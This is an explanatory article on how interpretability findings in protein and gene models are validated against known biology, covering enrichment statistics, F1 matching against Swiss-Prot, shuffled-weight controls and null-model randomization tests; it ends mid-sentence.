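# When matching a known mechanism validates an interpretability finding

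## How features and circuits are checked against known science

Interpretability research tries to work out which patterns a trained neural network picks out in its input and how it combines them to produce an output. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but it doesn't provide an explanation of how those numbers produce them. Researchers therefore use methods that extract pieces small enough to name, such as a unit that responds to one kind of binding site in proteins. They then have to show that each piece belongs to the network and is not a by-product of the method.

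Researchers often support an interpretability finding by showing that it matches existing science. Suppose a unit inside a protein model responds to the stretches of protein that biologists have labelled as zinc fingers (small folds that often bind DNA), and to little else. The network never saw those labels, which rest on decades of laboratory work, so the match seems unlikely to be luck. Researchers make the same argument when a circuit, or set of connected components, resembles a known signalling pathway or a textbook algorithm. The argument is sound if a faulty extraction of the feature or circuit would have been unlikely to produce the same match. This condition needs checking, because a large reference contains many entries that a finding could match by chance.

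Much of the evidence comes from biology because biologists have spent decades labelling proteins and genes in public databases that a program can read. Simon and Zou (2024) point out in *InterPLM*, a study of a protein language model, that judging whether a feature is interpretable remains subjective in most domains. These labels make it less so for proteins and genes.

### Activations, features and circuits

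A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every element of the input. ESM-2, the model that Simon and Zou studied, reads a protein as a string of amino acids. Its smallest version has six layers, each with 320 activations per amino acid. Geneformer reads a single cell as a list of genes ranked by how actively the cell uses them. It has 18 layers, each with 1,152 activations per gene.

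Individually, these numbers are poor units of explanation because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has numbers stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as each input involves only a few of the concepts. A *feature* is such a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that researchers take to stand for one concept.

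Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard tool for finding features. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{dict}}} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant offset, **d**ᵢ is the dictionary vector of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of feature *i* on this input. The first half of the SAE computes the strengths from **x**, and the second half adds up the weighted dictionary vectors. Training makes the sum as close to **x** as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. To keep most strengths at zero, Simon and Zou penalized the total strength. They gave each layer a dictionary of 10,240 features, 32 times the number of neurons. For Geneformer, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized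 biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, instead kept the 32 largest strengths out of 4,608 and set the rest to zero.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't include biology or anything the network later does with the activations **x**. An SAE returns a full dictionary for any activations, even those of a network with scrambled weights, so a dictionary entry alone is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

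A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. Simon and Zou mention edge detectors in vision models and word-copying mechanisms in language models. When the components are SAE features, the circuit is a diagram of linked features. Checking such a diagram against known science is much less standardised than checking a single feature. Kendiukhov measured how often pairs of Geneformer features in different layers are active at the same position. A feature for regulation of mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, was linked to a feature in a later layer for autophagy, the process by which a cell recycles its own parts. The two were active together roughly 750 times as often as they would be if they were independent. Biologists know this pairing well, and Kendiukhov counts it as recovering a known signalling axis. But a person recognised the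 match without using a score or threshold, and co-activation alone does not establish that the first feature drives the second.

### What the references contain

Four curated references come up again and again, and they hold rather different kinds of statement.

Gene Ontology consists of a controlled vocabulary for what genes do and a very large set of annotations that apply it. The vocabulary has three branches, which cover molecular functions, the places in the cell where they happen, and the biological processes they serve. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, count 39,906 terms, from "mitochondrion" to "tricarboxylic acid cycle". Each annotation links one gene product to one term and includes a code for its evidence. By July 2025, curators had extracted about 1.14 million experimentally supported annotations from over 185,000 papers.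 Computational pipelines add other annotations based on indirect evidence, and experts review many of the results. One such project uses evolutionary trees to infer the functions of genes from relatives with experimental evidence, which raises coverage of human protein-coding genes from 68% with experiments alone to 82%. Over three years the consortium removed 4,173 terms from the vocabulary and added 768, so the same feature can match a term in one release and fail to match in the next.

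Reactome describes human biology as single molecular steps, each with inputs and outputs, and links them into pathways. In June 2026 it held 16,423 reactions involving 11,694 human proteins, about 57% of all human proteins, according to *Eight quick tips for using the reactome knowledgebase* (Li, Milacic and colleagues, 2026). According to *Evaluating the predictive accuracy of curated biological pathways in a public knowledgebase*, a curator with a doctorate and laboratory experience drafts each entry from the literature, colleagues who took no part in the drafting check it, and outside specialists review it. Curators choose a minimum set of authoritative papers that supports the current expert consensus rather than trying to record every finding, and where they can they rely on two or more independent expert views (Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues, *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026*, 2025).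 Some human reactions are inferred from experiments on related proteins in other species.

Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database, labels proteins in finer detail, down to individual positions along the sequence, which makes it the natural reference for protein models. The release of November 2026 has 576,073 entries, and UniProt (2026) reports that their labels include about 1.33 million binding sites, 182,000 active sites (where an enzyme does its chemistry) and 222,000 domains (stretches that fold and function as a unit). Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017), in *On expert curation and scalability*, estimated that curators looked at 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and fully curated 8,000 to 10,000, setting aside those that were redundant, weakly supported or out of scope. An expert has evaluated every record, but not every label comes from an experiment. Bateman,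 Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, describe the records as summaries of information that is either experimentally verified or computationally predicted.

TRRUST is much smaller, but its entries are stronger claims. Each entry pairs a transcription factor, a protein that turns genes up or down, with a particular target gene that it regulates. *TRRUST v2* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2018) reports 8,444 such pairs for 800 human transcription factors. Software first searched abstracts for sentences that name a transcription factor and another gene. Curators then read about half of the 57,360 candidate sentences for humans and kept the ones that described regulation. A match with TRRUST therefore concerns which gene a transcription factor regulates, whereas a match with a Gene Ontology process indicates only that some genes take part in the same process.

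### Scoring a list of genes

For models that take genes as input, the usual method turns each feature into a short list of genes and tests the list for enrichment, meaning that it shares more genes with a known set than chance would give. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, describe this as the common next step when an interpretation method ranks genes by importance. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature is most active on average. For one Geneformer feature, the top genes are MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB, all involved in cell division. Kendiukhov then tested each list against the gene sets in Gene Ontology, Reactome, TRRUST, KEGG and STRING.

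The test is the one-sided Fisher test, which uses the hypergeometric distribution, the same arithmetic as drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. Let *N* be the number of genes in the background, meaning all the genes that could have entered the list. Let *K* be the number of those that belong to the known set, *n* the length of the list, and *k* the number of listed genes that belong to the set. The p-value is the probability of an overlap at least that large if the list were a random draw from the background:

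$$p = P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If 150 of 15,000 background genes belong to a pathway, a random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 pathway genes on average. The p-value for finding at least two on the list is about 0.017. It falls to about 0.001 for at least three and about 0.00004 for at least four.

Three genes out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks because the program tried so many pathways. Reactome had 2,825 in September 2025, and if all of them were this size, a random list would be expected to reach three genes in two or three of them. Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) tested lists of randomly chosen genes in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*. With a cut-off of 0.01, an average of 10.4 Reactome pathways came out as significant without correction, compared with 0.02 after correction.

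Most people, including Kendiukhov, use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It is meant to keep the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false results among those declared significant, at or below a chosen level α, usually 0.05. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *j* with *jα*/*m*. It then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is no greater than that bound, and declares every result up to and including that rank significant. With 2,825 pathways, the bound at rank 1 is about 0.00002. In the example above, a pathway would need five of the 20 genes to pass on its own. Four would be enough if at least three pathways did that well, since the bound at rank 3 is about 0.00005. Researchers make many mistakes in running these tests, and a poor choice of background is a notorious one.

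Even a flawless test rules out only a list drawn at random from the background, and hardly any extraction method, however bad, draws genes at random. A direction that tracked the most active genes in a cell would produce a list full of ribosomal genes, which fill whole pathways by themselves. Genes in the same pathway also tend to rise and fall together, as Bora and colleagues note, so almost any method that groups genes by their activity will group some pathways. An FDR of 5% is calculated against random lists, so it does not measure how many worthless features would match.

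### Scoring labelled positions

A protein model allows a more direct comparison, because both the feature and the label attach to particular amino acids. Simon and Zou began by rescaling each feature so that its largest activation over 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins equals 1. They then set a threshold and called the feature "on" wherever its activation exceeded it. Every position now falls into one of four classes, according to whether the feature is on and whether the label is present. Precision is the share of "on" positions that carry the label, and recall is the share of labelled positions where the feature is on. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

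$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Say a feature is on at 100 positions, 80 of which lie in binding sites, and the proteins contain 160 binding-site positions altogether. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. (Simon and Zou actually computed recall over whole domains, an adjustment that favours features which pick out one small part of a long domain.)

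They tried five thresholds for each pairing of a feature with one of 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and kept the threshold with the best F1. With about 22 million combinations per layer, a few could score well by chance. They therefore split the proteins into halves and counted a pair as a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 in both the half used for selection and the other half.

Checking features on the second half of the data removes those that matched a label by chance, but not those that match only because the label is common. If a label covered half of all positions, a feature active at every position would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. It would pass the threshold in both halves without detecting anything. For a label on 1% of positions, the same feature would score 0.02. An F1 of 0.5 therefore shows strong agreement for a rare label but may show none for a common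 one.

Match rates from enrichment tests and F1 scores are hard to compare. An enrichment test can count a feature as a match based on four genes out of 20, even if the other 16 are unexplained. F1 measures the size of the agreement but does not give a p-value.

### What a match is worth

Whatever the score, how far a match should change anyone's mind depends on two probabilities. One is the chance of a match if the finding is real, the other the chance of a match if it is an artefact, that is, a product of the extraction method or of the raw data that reflects nothing the network learned. Their quotient is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

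$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{artefact})}$$

Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being real before the test, and half of real features match. If 45% of artefacts also match, the ratio of the two match rates is 0.50/0.45, or about 1.1, and a match raises the probability that the feature is real to about 53%. If only 0.5% of artefacts match, the ratio is 100 and the probability rises to about 99%. The features, database and test could be identical in both cases. If the starting probability is 10% instead, the same ratios give probabilities of about 11% and 92%.

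Papers tend to report the share of features that match known science, but this figure does not show how strongly a match suggests that a feature is real. If real features and artefacts are equally common, and 50% of real features and 45% of artefacts match, the overall rate is 47.5% and a match is nearly worthless as evidence. The overall rate is also 47.5% if 94.5% of real features and 0.5% of artefacts match, but a match is then nearly conclusive. Kendiukhov found at least one significant enrichment for 52.4% of Geneformer's features, and that figure alone is compatible with either situation. A few striking examples are even less informative. Chen and colleagues warn that papers often show only the cases where an explanation agrees with known biology, and readers who see only those cases cannot estimate how often real features or artefacts match.

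The chance that an artefact would match known science is hard to estimate, because researchers have no set of confirmed artefacts to test. Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "real" should mean. Some consider recovering known facts sufficient validation, because a faulty method would be unlikely to recover them. Others accept a match only if it beats a null model, which is a version of the network, features, labels or reference in which the claimed relation is absent by construction. A third group holds that even a match that passes this test shows only what information the activations carry, not whether the network uses it.

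## The view that recovering known facts validates a finding

Researchers who accept a match with known science as validation are treating the known fact as what laboratories call a positive control. A chemist who builds a new detector for lead, for example, first tries it on water with lead added. If the detector responds, the chemist has some reason to trust its readings on river water, where the amount of lead is unknown, but if it doesn't, those readings can't be trusted. In interpretability, the known fact corresponds to the water with lead added, and the extraction method corresponds to the detector.

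Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, make the argument explicitly. They trained SAEs on a version of ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, then trained a linear model to predict from the SAE features where in the cell a protein ends up. Several of the features with the most weight in predicting the nucleus responded to nuclear localization signals, short stretches of a protein that get it carried into the nucleus. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists hadn't already known about these signals, the features would have given them a strong hypothesis to test. The same procedure also found a feature that helps to predict membrane proteins and responds mainly to runs of alanine, for which they know of no clear function. On the positive-control argument, that feature deserves a closer look because the method has already found signals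 known to be real.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* takes the same approach to nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The features associated with a high melting temperature include known stabilisers such as disulfide bonds, and the study then proposes other, previously uncharacterised amino acids as candidate stabilisers.

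Matches of this kind are unlikely to be luck. ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden amino acids, without any labels, so if a feature and a label pick out the same stretch in protein after protein, the obvious explanation is that both track something in the proteins. Imperfect matches can be just as persuasive. Simon and Zou found a feature with an F1 of 0.998 for the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins that bring nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. Two neighbouring features scored lower on the same label, at 0.793 and 0.611, because they also responded to other barrel-shaped proteins.

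Language models rarely allow such a check. Someone who finds a feature that seems to stand for sarcasm has to read the passages that activate it and decide whether they are sarcastic. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, a 2026 essay on single-cell models, contrasts this with biology, where a researcher can consult curated databases, look up what happened when experimenters silenced a gene with CRISPR, or design a new experiment. A claimed discovery can then turn out to be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with how convincing it looked. (Language isn't entirely without answer keys. Simon and Zou mention work on chess and Othello games written as text, where the state of the board provides the labels.)

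The essay does not treat a match as sufficient, though. It also requires a finding to outperform trivial baselines, survive the removal of confounds, hold up when researchers disable the components involved, and recur in other cell types or models. A positive control alone does not show how often artefacts match, since a detector that beeps at every sample would pass. The chemist would also run a blank, a sample known to contain no lead, and Simon and Zou ran a similar control.

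### ESM-2 features against Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou divided the proteins into a validation half, used for selection, and a test half. They kept a concept if the validation half contained more than 10 separate stretches with that label, or more than 1,500 labelled amino acids. The 433 remaining concepts include active sites, zinc fingers, signal peptides (which mark a protein for export) and many kinds of domain. A feature needed an F1 above 0.5 in both halves to match a concept.

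In Simon and Zou's 2024 preprint, up to 2,548 features per layer passed the test, compared with at most 46 of the network's neurons. The features covered 143 concepts, while the neurons covered 15. Simon and Zou consider this difference strong evidence for superposition, since the concepts are evidently in the activations but rarely correspond to single neurons.

The raw counts of 46 matching neurons and 2,548 matching features somewhat overstate the SAE's advantage, because each layer has 320 neurons and 10,240 features. In the best layers, about 14% of neurons and 25% of features match, which is a real gap but a far smaller one. The number of concepts matched is the better comparison, although each concept still had 32 times as many features as neurons that it could match. Simon and Zou also trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot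 on a fifth of the validation half, so the SAEs they describe are the ones most favourable to a match. They did not use the test half to choose the SAEs, so the matches themselves are not a product of that choice.

Some of the apparent errors strengthen the case. Feature f/939 responds to a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, a separate database of protein families, and found a Nudix motif recorded there. The position counted as a false positive in the F1 score only because Swiss-Prot lacked the label. Correctly predicting a motif that the reference had missed is better evidence than matching another existing label.

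The reviewers who assessed the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, were interested but asked whether BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences, would also have suggested the Nudix label. Biologists normally label a new protein by running BLAST and copying the labels of the protein's relatives. If that would have worked here, the feature still detects Nudix boxes, but finding the missing label doesn't require a neural network.

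*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) tests predictions on data further removed from the reference. The study labelled SAE features by aligning them with functional annotations, then compared their activations on mutated proteins with results from deep mutational scanning, which measures the effects of very many mutations in the laboratory. Proteins lost more function when a mutation pushed a labelled feature below its normal activation at more positions. Neither the features nor their labels were based on the laboratory measurements. The result is good evidence that the features track something biologically important, but weaker evidence for the particular labels, because a damaging mutation may disturb a network's activations generally, and unlabelled features might track the damage just as well.

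### Counting recall by domain

A matching score needs to account for labels that are much coarser than features. Feature f/7653 is on at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It made no false detections in the test half, which contained 45 of these proteins. But Swiss-Prot labels the whole domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so nearly all the labelled positions counted as misses. The feature's recall was 0.011, and its F1 would have been about 0.02.

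Simon and Zou thought this absurd for a feature that finds every recombinase. They kept precision as a count of amino acids but changed recall to a count of domains:

$$\text{recall}_{\text{domain}} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one true positive}}{\text{all domains with the label}}$$

Feature f/7653 hits all the domains, so its recall rises to 1.0, and its F1 does too.

The change also makes chance matches easier, at least in principle. Take a feature that is on at a random fraction *q* of positions, and a label made up of domains of length *L*. Ordinary recall is *q* on average. Domain recall is the probability of at least one hit in a domain:

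$$1-(1-q)^L$$

If a feature unrelated to the label is on at 1% of positions, and each domain is 180 amino acids long, its ordinary recall is 0.01 but its domain recall is 0.84. It finds most of the domains only because they are long. When the label covers a single amino acid, such as an active site, the two recalls are equal.

Precision limits how often random features pass, because a random feature's precision is only the share of all positions that carry the label. Even with perfect recall, F1 exceeds 0.5 only if precision exceeds one third. If the label covers 40% of positions, the random feature's F1 rises from 0.02 under ordinary recall to 0.54 under domain recall, and it passes. So the adjustment allows random features to pass only when a label is both long and very common.

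A subtler problem is which label a feature deserves. A hundred features could each be active at a different pair of positions in the recombinase domain and nowhere else. All would have perfect precision and perfect domain recall, so all would count as recombinase features, even if one responded to the part of the enzyme that cuts DNA and another to a loop that happens to be conserved in the family. This probably helps to explain why thousands of features match so few concepts. If the maxima of 2,548 features and 143 concepts come from the same layer, the average is about 18 features per concept. A high score is good evidence that such a feature picks out recombinases, but much weaker evidence that it represents the whole domain, because the score no longer includes ordinary recall, which would have shown the difference.

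### The same test on shuffled weights

Simon and Zou's most important evidence comes from a scrambled copy of ESM-2. They shuffled the numbers within each block of the trained network's weights and biases, so the copy had the same architecture and the same numbers as the original but no longer computed anything useful. They fed it the same proteins, trained SAEs on its activations and scored the features with the same pipeline. No feature matched any of the biological concepts.

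This result largely removes the worry about domain recall. The scrambled network's features were tested with the same easier definition of recall, the same choice of five thresholds and the same 433 chances to match. If random features could pass by matching long, common labels, some of the scrambled network's features should have passed too.

The scrambled network's six layers, with 10,240 features each, gave 61,440 chances for a false match and produced none. If the attempts were independent, a false-match rate above roughly 1 in 20,000 would have had at least a 95% chance of producing one. At that rate, a dictionary would contain half a false match on average, compared with 2,548 real ones in the best layer. The attempts weren't independent, since all the features came from scrambled weights of the same network, but even if the bound were wrong by a factor of 100, a dictionary would contain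 only about 50 false matches. Simon and Zou also gave the real network more chances to produce a good dictionary, training 20 SAEs per layer for it and trying six SAE settings per layer for the scrambled one, but 14 more tries per layer seem unlikely to raise the number of matches from zero to thousands.

But hundreds of the scrambled network's features each matched a single type of amino acid, such as glycine, with an F1 above 0.5.

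ESM-2 starts by looking up a list of numbers for each amino acid in the sequence. Shuffling the lookup table changes the lists, but glycine and leucine still get different ones. Each layer then adds its output to its input, so a trace of the original amino acid survives to the end. An SAE can pick up that trace even if the network has no useful knowledge of proteins. To detect a zinc finger, however, a network has to recognize how the amino acids that hold the zinc are arranged along the chain, since plenty of other proteins contain the same amino acids. This requires combining information from several positions in the right way, and shuffling destroys that ability.

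The same control therefore supports the Swiss-Prot matches and undermines the amino-acid ones. A network with scrambled weights is very unlikely to produce a feature that matches the zinc-finger label, so the likelihood ratio is large when a feature of the trained network does. But scrambled networks produce hundreds of features that match glycine, so for a glycine match the ratio may be close to 1. The trained network surely does represent glycine, but the match isn't evidence that training contributed to this. Simon and Zou similarly conclude that SAEs capture properties of the data as well as properties of the model.

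Many biological labels are tied to particular amino acids, so the boundary between these two cases matters. Disulfide bonds, for example, join pairs of cysteines. A feature that is on at every cysteine would find all the labelled bonds, and it would pass the threshold if more than a third of cysteines carried the label. Some of the scrambled network's hundreds of features were presumably cysteine features, and none of them passed. That is reassuring for this set of labels and this threshold, but a looser threshold, or a set of proteins in which most cysteines form bonds, could give a different result.

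Results from larger networks also support this view. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same F1 score to 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, using dictionaries of equal size for two versions of ESM-2. Features from the 3-billion-parameter version covered 233 concepts, compared with 72 or 95 for the 8-million-parameter version, depending on the type of SAE. Simon and Zou likewise report, in a revised version of their preprint, that a network with 650 million parameters captures substantially more concepts than the small one. If matches came from the SAE or the labels alone, there would be little reason to expect more of them in a better network. But the larger network also has wider activations, so some of the increase might come from width rather than from what the network learned. Testing a scrambled copy of the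 larger network would help separate the two.

Scrambling the weights shows that the matches depend on training, but it does not rule out every uninteresting explanation. ESM-2 could have learned little more than which sequences resemble one another, which is roughly what BLAST measures, and its features would still match Swiss-Prot. The result therefore supports the claim that the network has learned to recognise zinc fingers, but gives much less support to the claim that it has learned how they work.

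### What other protein studies counted as validation

Adams and colleagues used two kinds of match. For protein families, they took the protein that activated a feature most strongly, looked up its InterPro family and measured how well the feature's activation identified other members. They called the feature family-specific if its F1 exceeded 0.7 on held-out proteins. In some ways this is stricter than Simon and Zou's rule. Each feature is tested against one family rather than 433 concepts, so it has far fewer chances to match by accident. Adams and colleagues also grouped the proteins to keep close copies of those used to set the threshold out of the test. Simon and Zou don't describe such a step. If near-identical proteins fell into both halves of their data, a feature that responds to a quirk of those proteins could pass the check in both.

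The other kind of match was looser. Adams and colleagues trained linear models on the SAE features for four prediction tasks, then inspected the features with the largest weights for known biology. They say they chose which layers to discuss partly based on which features they found interpretable or notable. The nuclear localization signals are therefore a striking example, without a rate showing how often the inspected features matched known biology.

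The control in the February 2025 preprint was a second set of linear models trained directly on ESM-2's activations, which performed about as well as those trained on SAE features. This shows that the SAE kept the information the tasks needed, but not how often features from an untrained network would look like known biology. The preprint reports no run on such a network.

Simon and Zou's shuffled-weights result helps show which of these rediscoveries support the method. For thermostability, meaning how much heat a protein withstands, the features with the largest weights in the middle layers responded to single amino acids. One of them was glutamine, and biologists already knew that heat-resistant proteins tend to contain little of it. The match is correct, and Adams and colleagues reasonably conclude that the task depends largely on simple amino-acid statistics. But a scrambled network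 would probably also have features for single amino acids, so this rediscovery does little to validate the method. One of the nuclear features is much better evidence, because nothing in the shuffled-weights result suggests that a scrambled network could produce it. It responds to signals made of two clusters of lysine and arginine, even when the length of the gap between them varies.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do the matching in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they asked Claude to compare the SAE's output with what was known about each protein, such as its family, molecular function and location in the cell, and then to describe the features in plain English. One description was of proteins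 that carry ions or amino acids across membranes. The features most often encoded protein family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

This method can handle knowledge that doesn't come as labels on positions, but it makes the chance of a false match harder to estimate. A language model can usually find something that a group of proteins has in common, and MIT News describes no trial in which Claude received groups with nothing in common, or features from a scrambled network. James Fraser, a biophysicist who had no part in the work, told Lius, in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, that he welcomed the look inside the models but found it very hard to work out what the features reveal. Simon and Zou also had Claude write descriptions, but they tested each one by having Claude use it to predict how strongly the feature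 would respond to proteins Claude had not seen. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72. Descriptions vague enough to fit almost any protein would be unlikely to predict responses that well.

Simon and Zou's score has since been used beyond proteins. Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied it to features from Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, and described the agreement with known biological concepts as validating many of them. One feature, f/19746, became associated with prophages, which are viral genomes lodged in the DNA of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, later tested that feature on its own genomes. The feature responded to prophages, but its label fit some genomes much better than others. In some it was active cleanly across the prophage regions, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.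 Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2.

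## The view that a match counts only if it beats a null model

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that a claim to have found a mechanism should require a control such as randomizing the network's weights. If a method produces an equally convincing explanation of a network with random weights, which contains no relevant mechanism, then its explanation of the trained network is no reason to think that the trained network contains the mechanism. Simon and Zou ran such a control by shuffling the weights of ESM-2, although their Swiss-Prot matches would have looked just as good without it. Adams and colleagues published their rediscoveries without such a control.

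Méloux and colleagues call an interpretability method's explanation of a random network a "dead salmon", and they cite examples for most popular methods, including SAEs. Running a method on random networks gives an estimate of how often one kind of artefact matches the known mechanism.

### What happened to the salmon

The name comes from a brain-scanning experiment. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. The scanner recorded a signal related to blood oxygen in 8,064 small volumes, called voxels. For each voxel, Bennett and colleagues tested whether the signal was higher while a photograph was on the screen than during the rests between photographs.

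Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. With 8,064 tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce about eight. Neighbouring voxels also have similar signals, partly because the software smooths the images, so false positives tend to clump and look like a small active region. Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests in two ways, first with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and then by limiting the probability of even one false positive. No voxels remained significant under either correction, even with a limit of 25% instead of 5%.

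Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that he wanted to encourage the minority of researchers who reported uncorrected statistics to start correcting them. In the journal article of the same title, he and his colleagues counted 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008, of which 74% had applied a correction. Many people nevertheless cite the salmon as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the article's only image, which shows the voxels before correction, while the result after correction appears only in the text. The original data are lost, but Taylor and colleagues scanned another dead fish and got the same results as the original study, both before and after correction.

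Méloux and colleagues also describe Bennett and colleagues' study slightly inaccurately. They write that standard analyses of the time found regions predictive of social emotions. But the study compared photographs with rest, not one emotion with another, and most published studies in the journals Bennett and colleagues surveyed already used a correction.

The slip matters a little because it hides how much harder the problem is in interpretability. Researchers checking a match with known biology need more than the routine correction that removed the salmon's apparent brain activity. They also need to apply the method to something that resembles the real network but lacks the mechanism.

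### Earlier tests against randomness

Researchers had been doing this for years with other methods. Saliency maps colour the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier's decision. A map that highlights the bird in a picture of a bird looks right, much as a feature that matches a known pathway does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random ones. They worked in 17 steps from the output back towards the input and recomputed the maps after each step.

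Maps from a method called guided backpropagation didn't change when none of the trained weights were left. Maps from the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, did change, so that method passed. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a less clear result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative importance soon had no correlation with the original. Such methods roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so the image is visible in the map regardless of what the network is doing. Adebayo and colleagues got very similar pictures from an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

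*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested networks trained on shuffled labels. A network can only memorise such labels, so its saliency maps shouldn't reflect any real relationship between images and labels. The maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes this test depends on the images. If a picture contains only a bird, the right map for a trained network may look much like the map for a random one. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation picked out the right object, gave visibly different maps for a random network, and passed. So a method may fail against a null model on one dataset only because good and bad explanations look alike there.

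Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomised the labels instead of the network. They were studying probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A probe may succeed because the network represents parts of speech, or because the probe has learned to tag words by itself. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained a probe to predict those. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

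$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the first did nearly as well on random tags as on real ones.

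Control tasks have a weakness too, because they assume that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Other experiments in the study suggested the opposite, so the high score probably came partly from the activations and not just from the probe. Researchers still use control tasks, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports positive selectivity for all 50 of its main probes, even when the control used real labels shuffled among activations from the same position in the text.

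For circuits, the closest precedent is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024). Shi and colleagues reasoned that an ideal circuit should do the task as well as the whole network, leave the network unable to do the task when removed, and have no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that programmers had built into networks met all three conditions, but none of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers did. The best of those four, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, met two. A circuit for completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year met none, and Shi and colleagues could delete about half its connections without making it less faithful.

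Shi and colleagues then compared each discovered circuit with 100 random ones from the same trained network, and the discovered circuits did much better. The circuit for years, for instance, reproduced the network's behaviour more faithfully than random circuits 90% the size of the whole network. It is therefore much better than a random choice of connections, though it isn't the neat mechanism that the word "circuit" suggests. But because the comparison used only a trained network, it doesn't show whether the same search would find an equally good circuit in a network with random weights.

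### The randomization test

Méloux and colleagues propose one test for all these methods. Researchers choose a statistic *T* that measures how well the explanation does, such as a probe's accuracy. For a study of matches, *T* could be the number of SAE features that match Swiss-Prot. They compute it for the trained network, then create *B* randomized versions of the network, rerun the whole method on each and compute *T* again. The p-value is:

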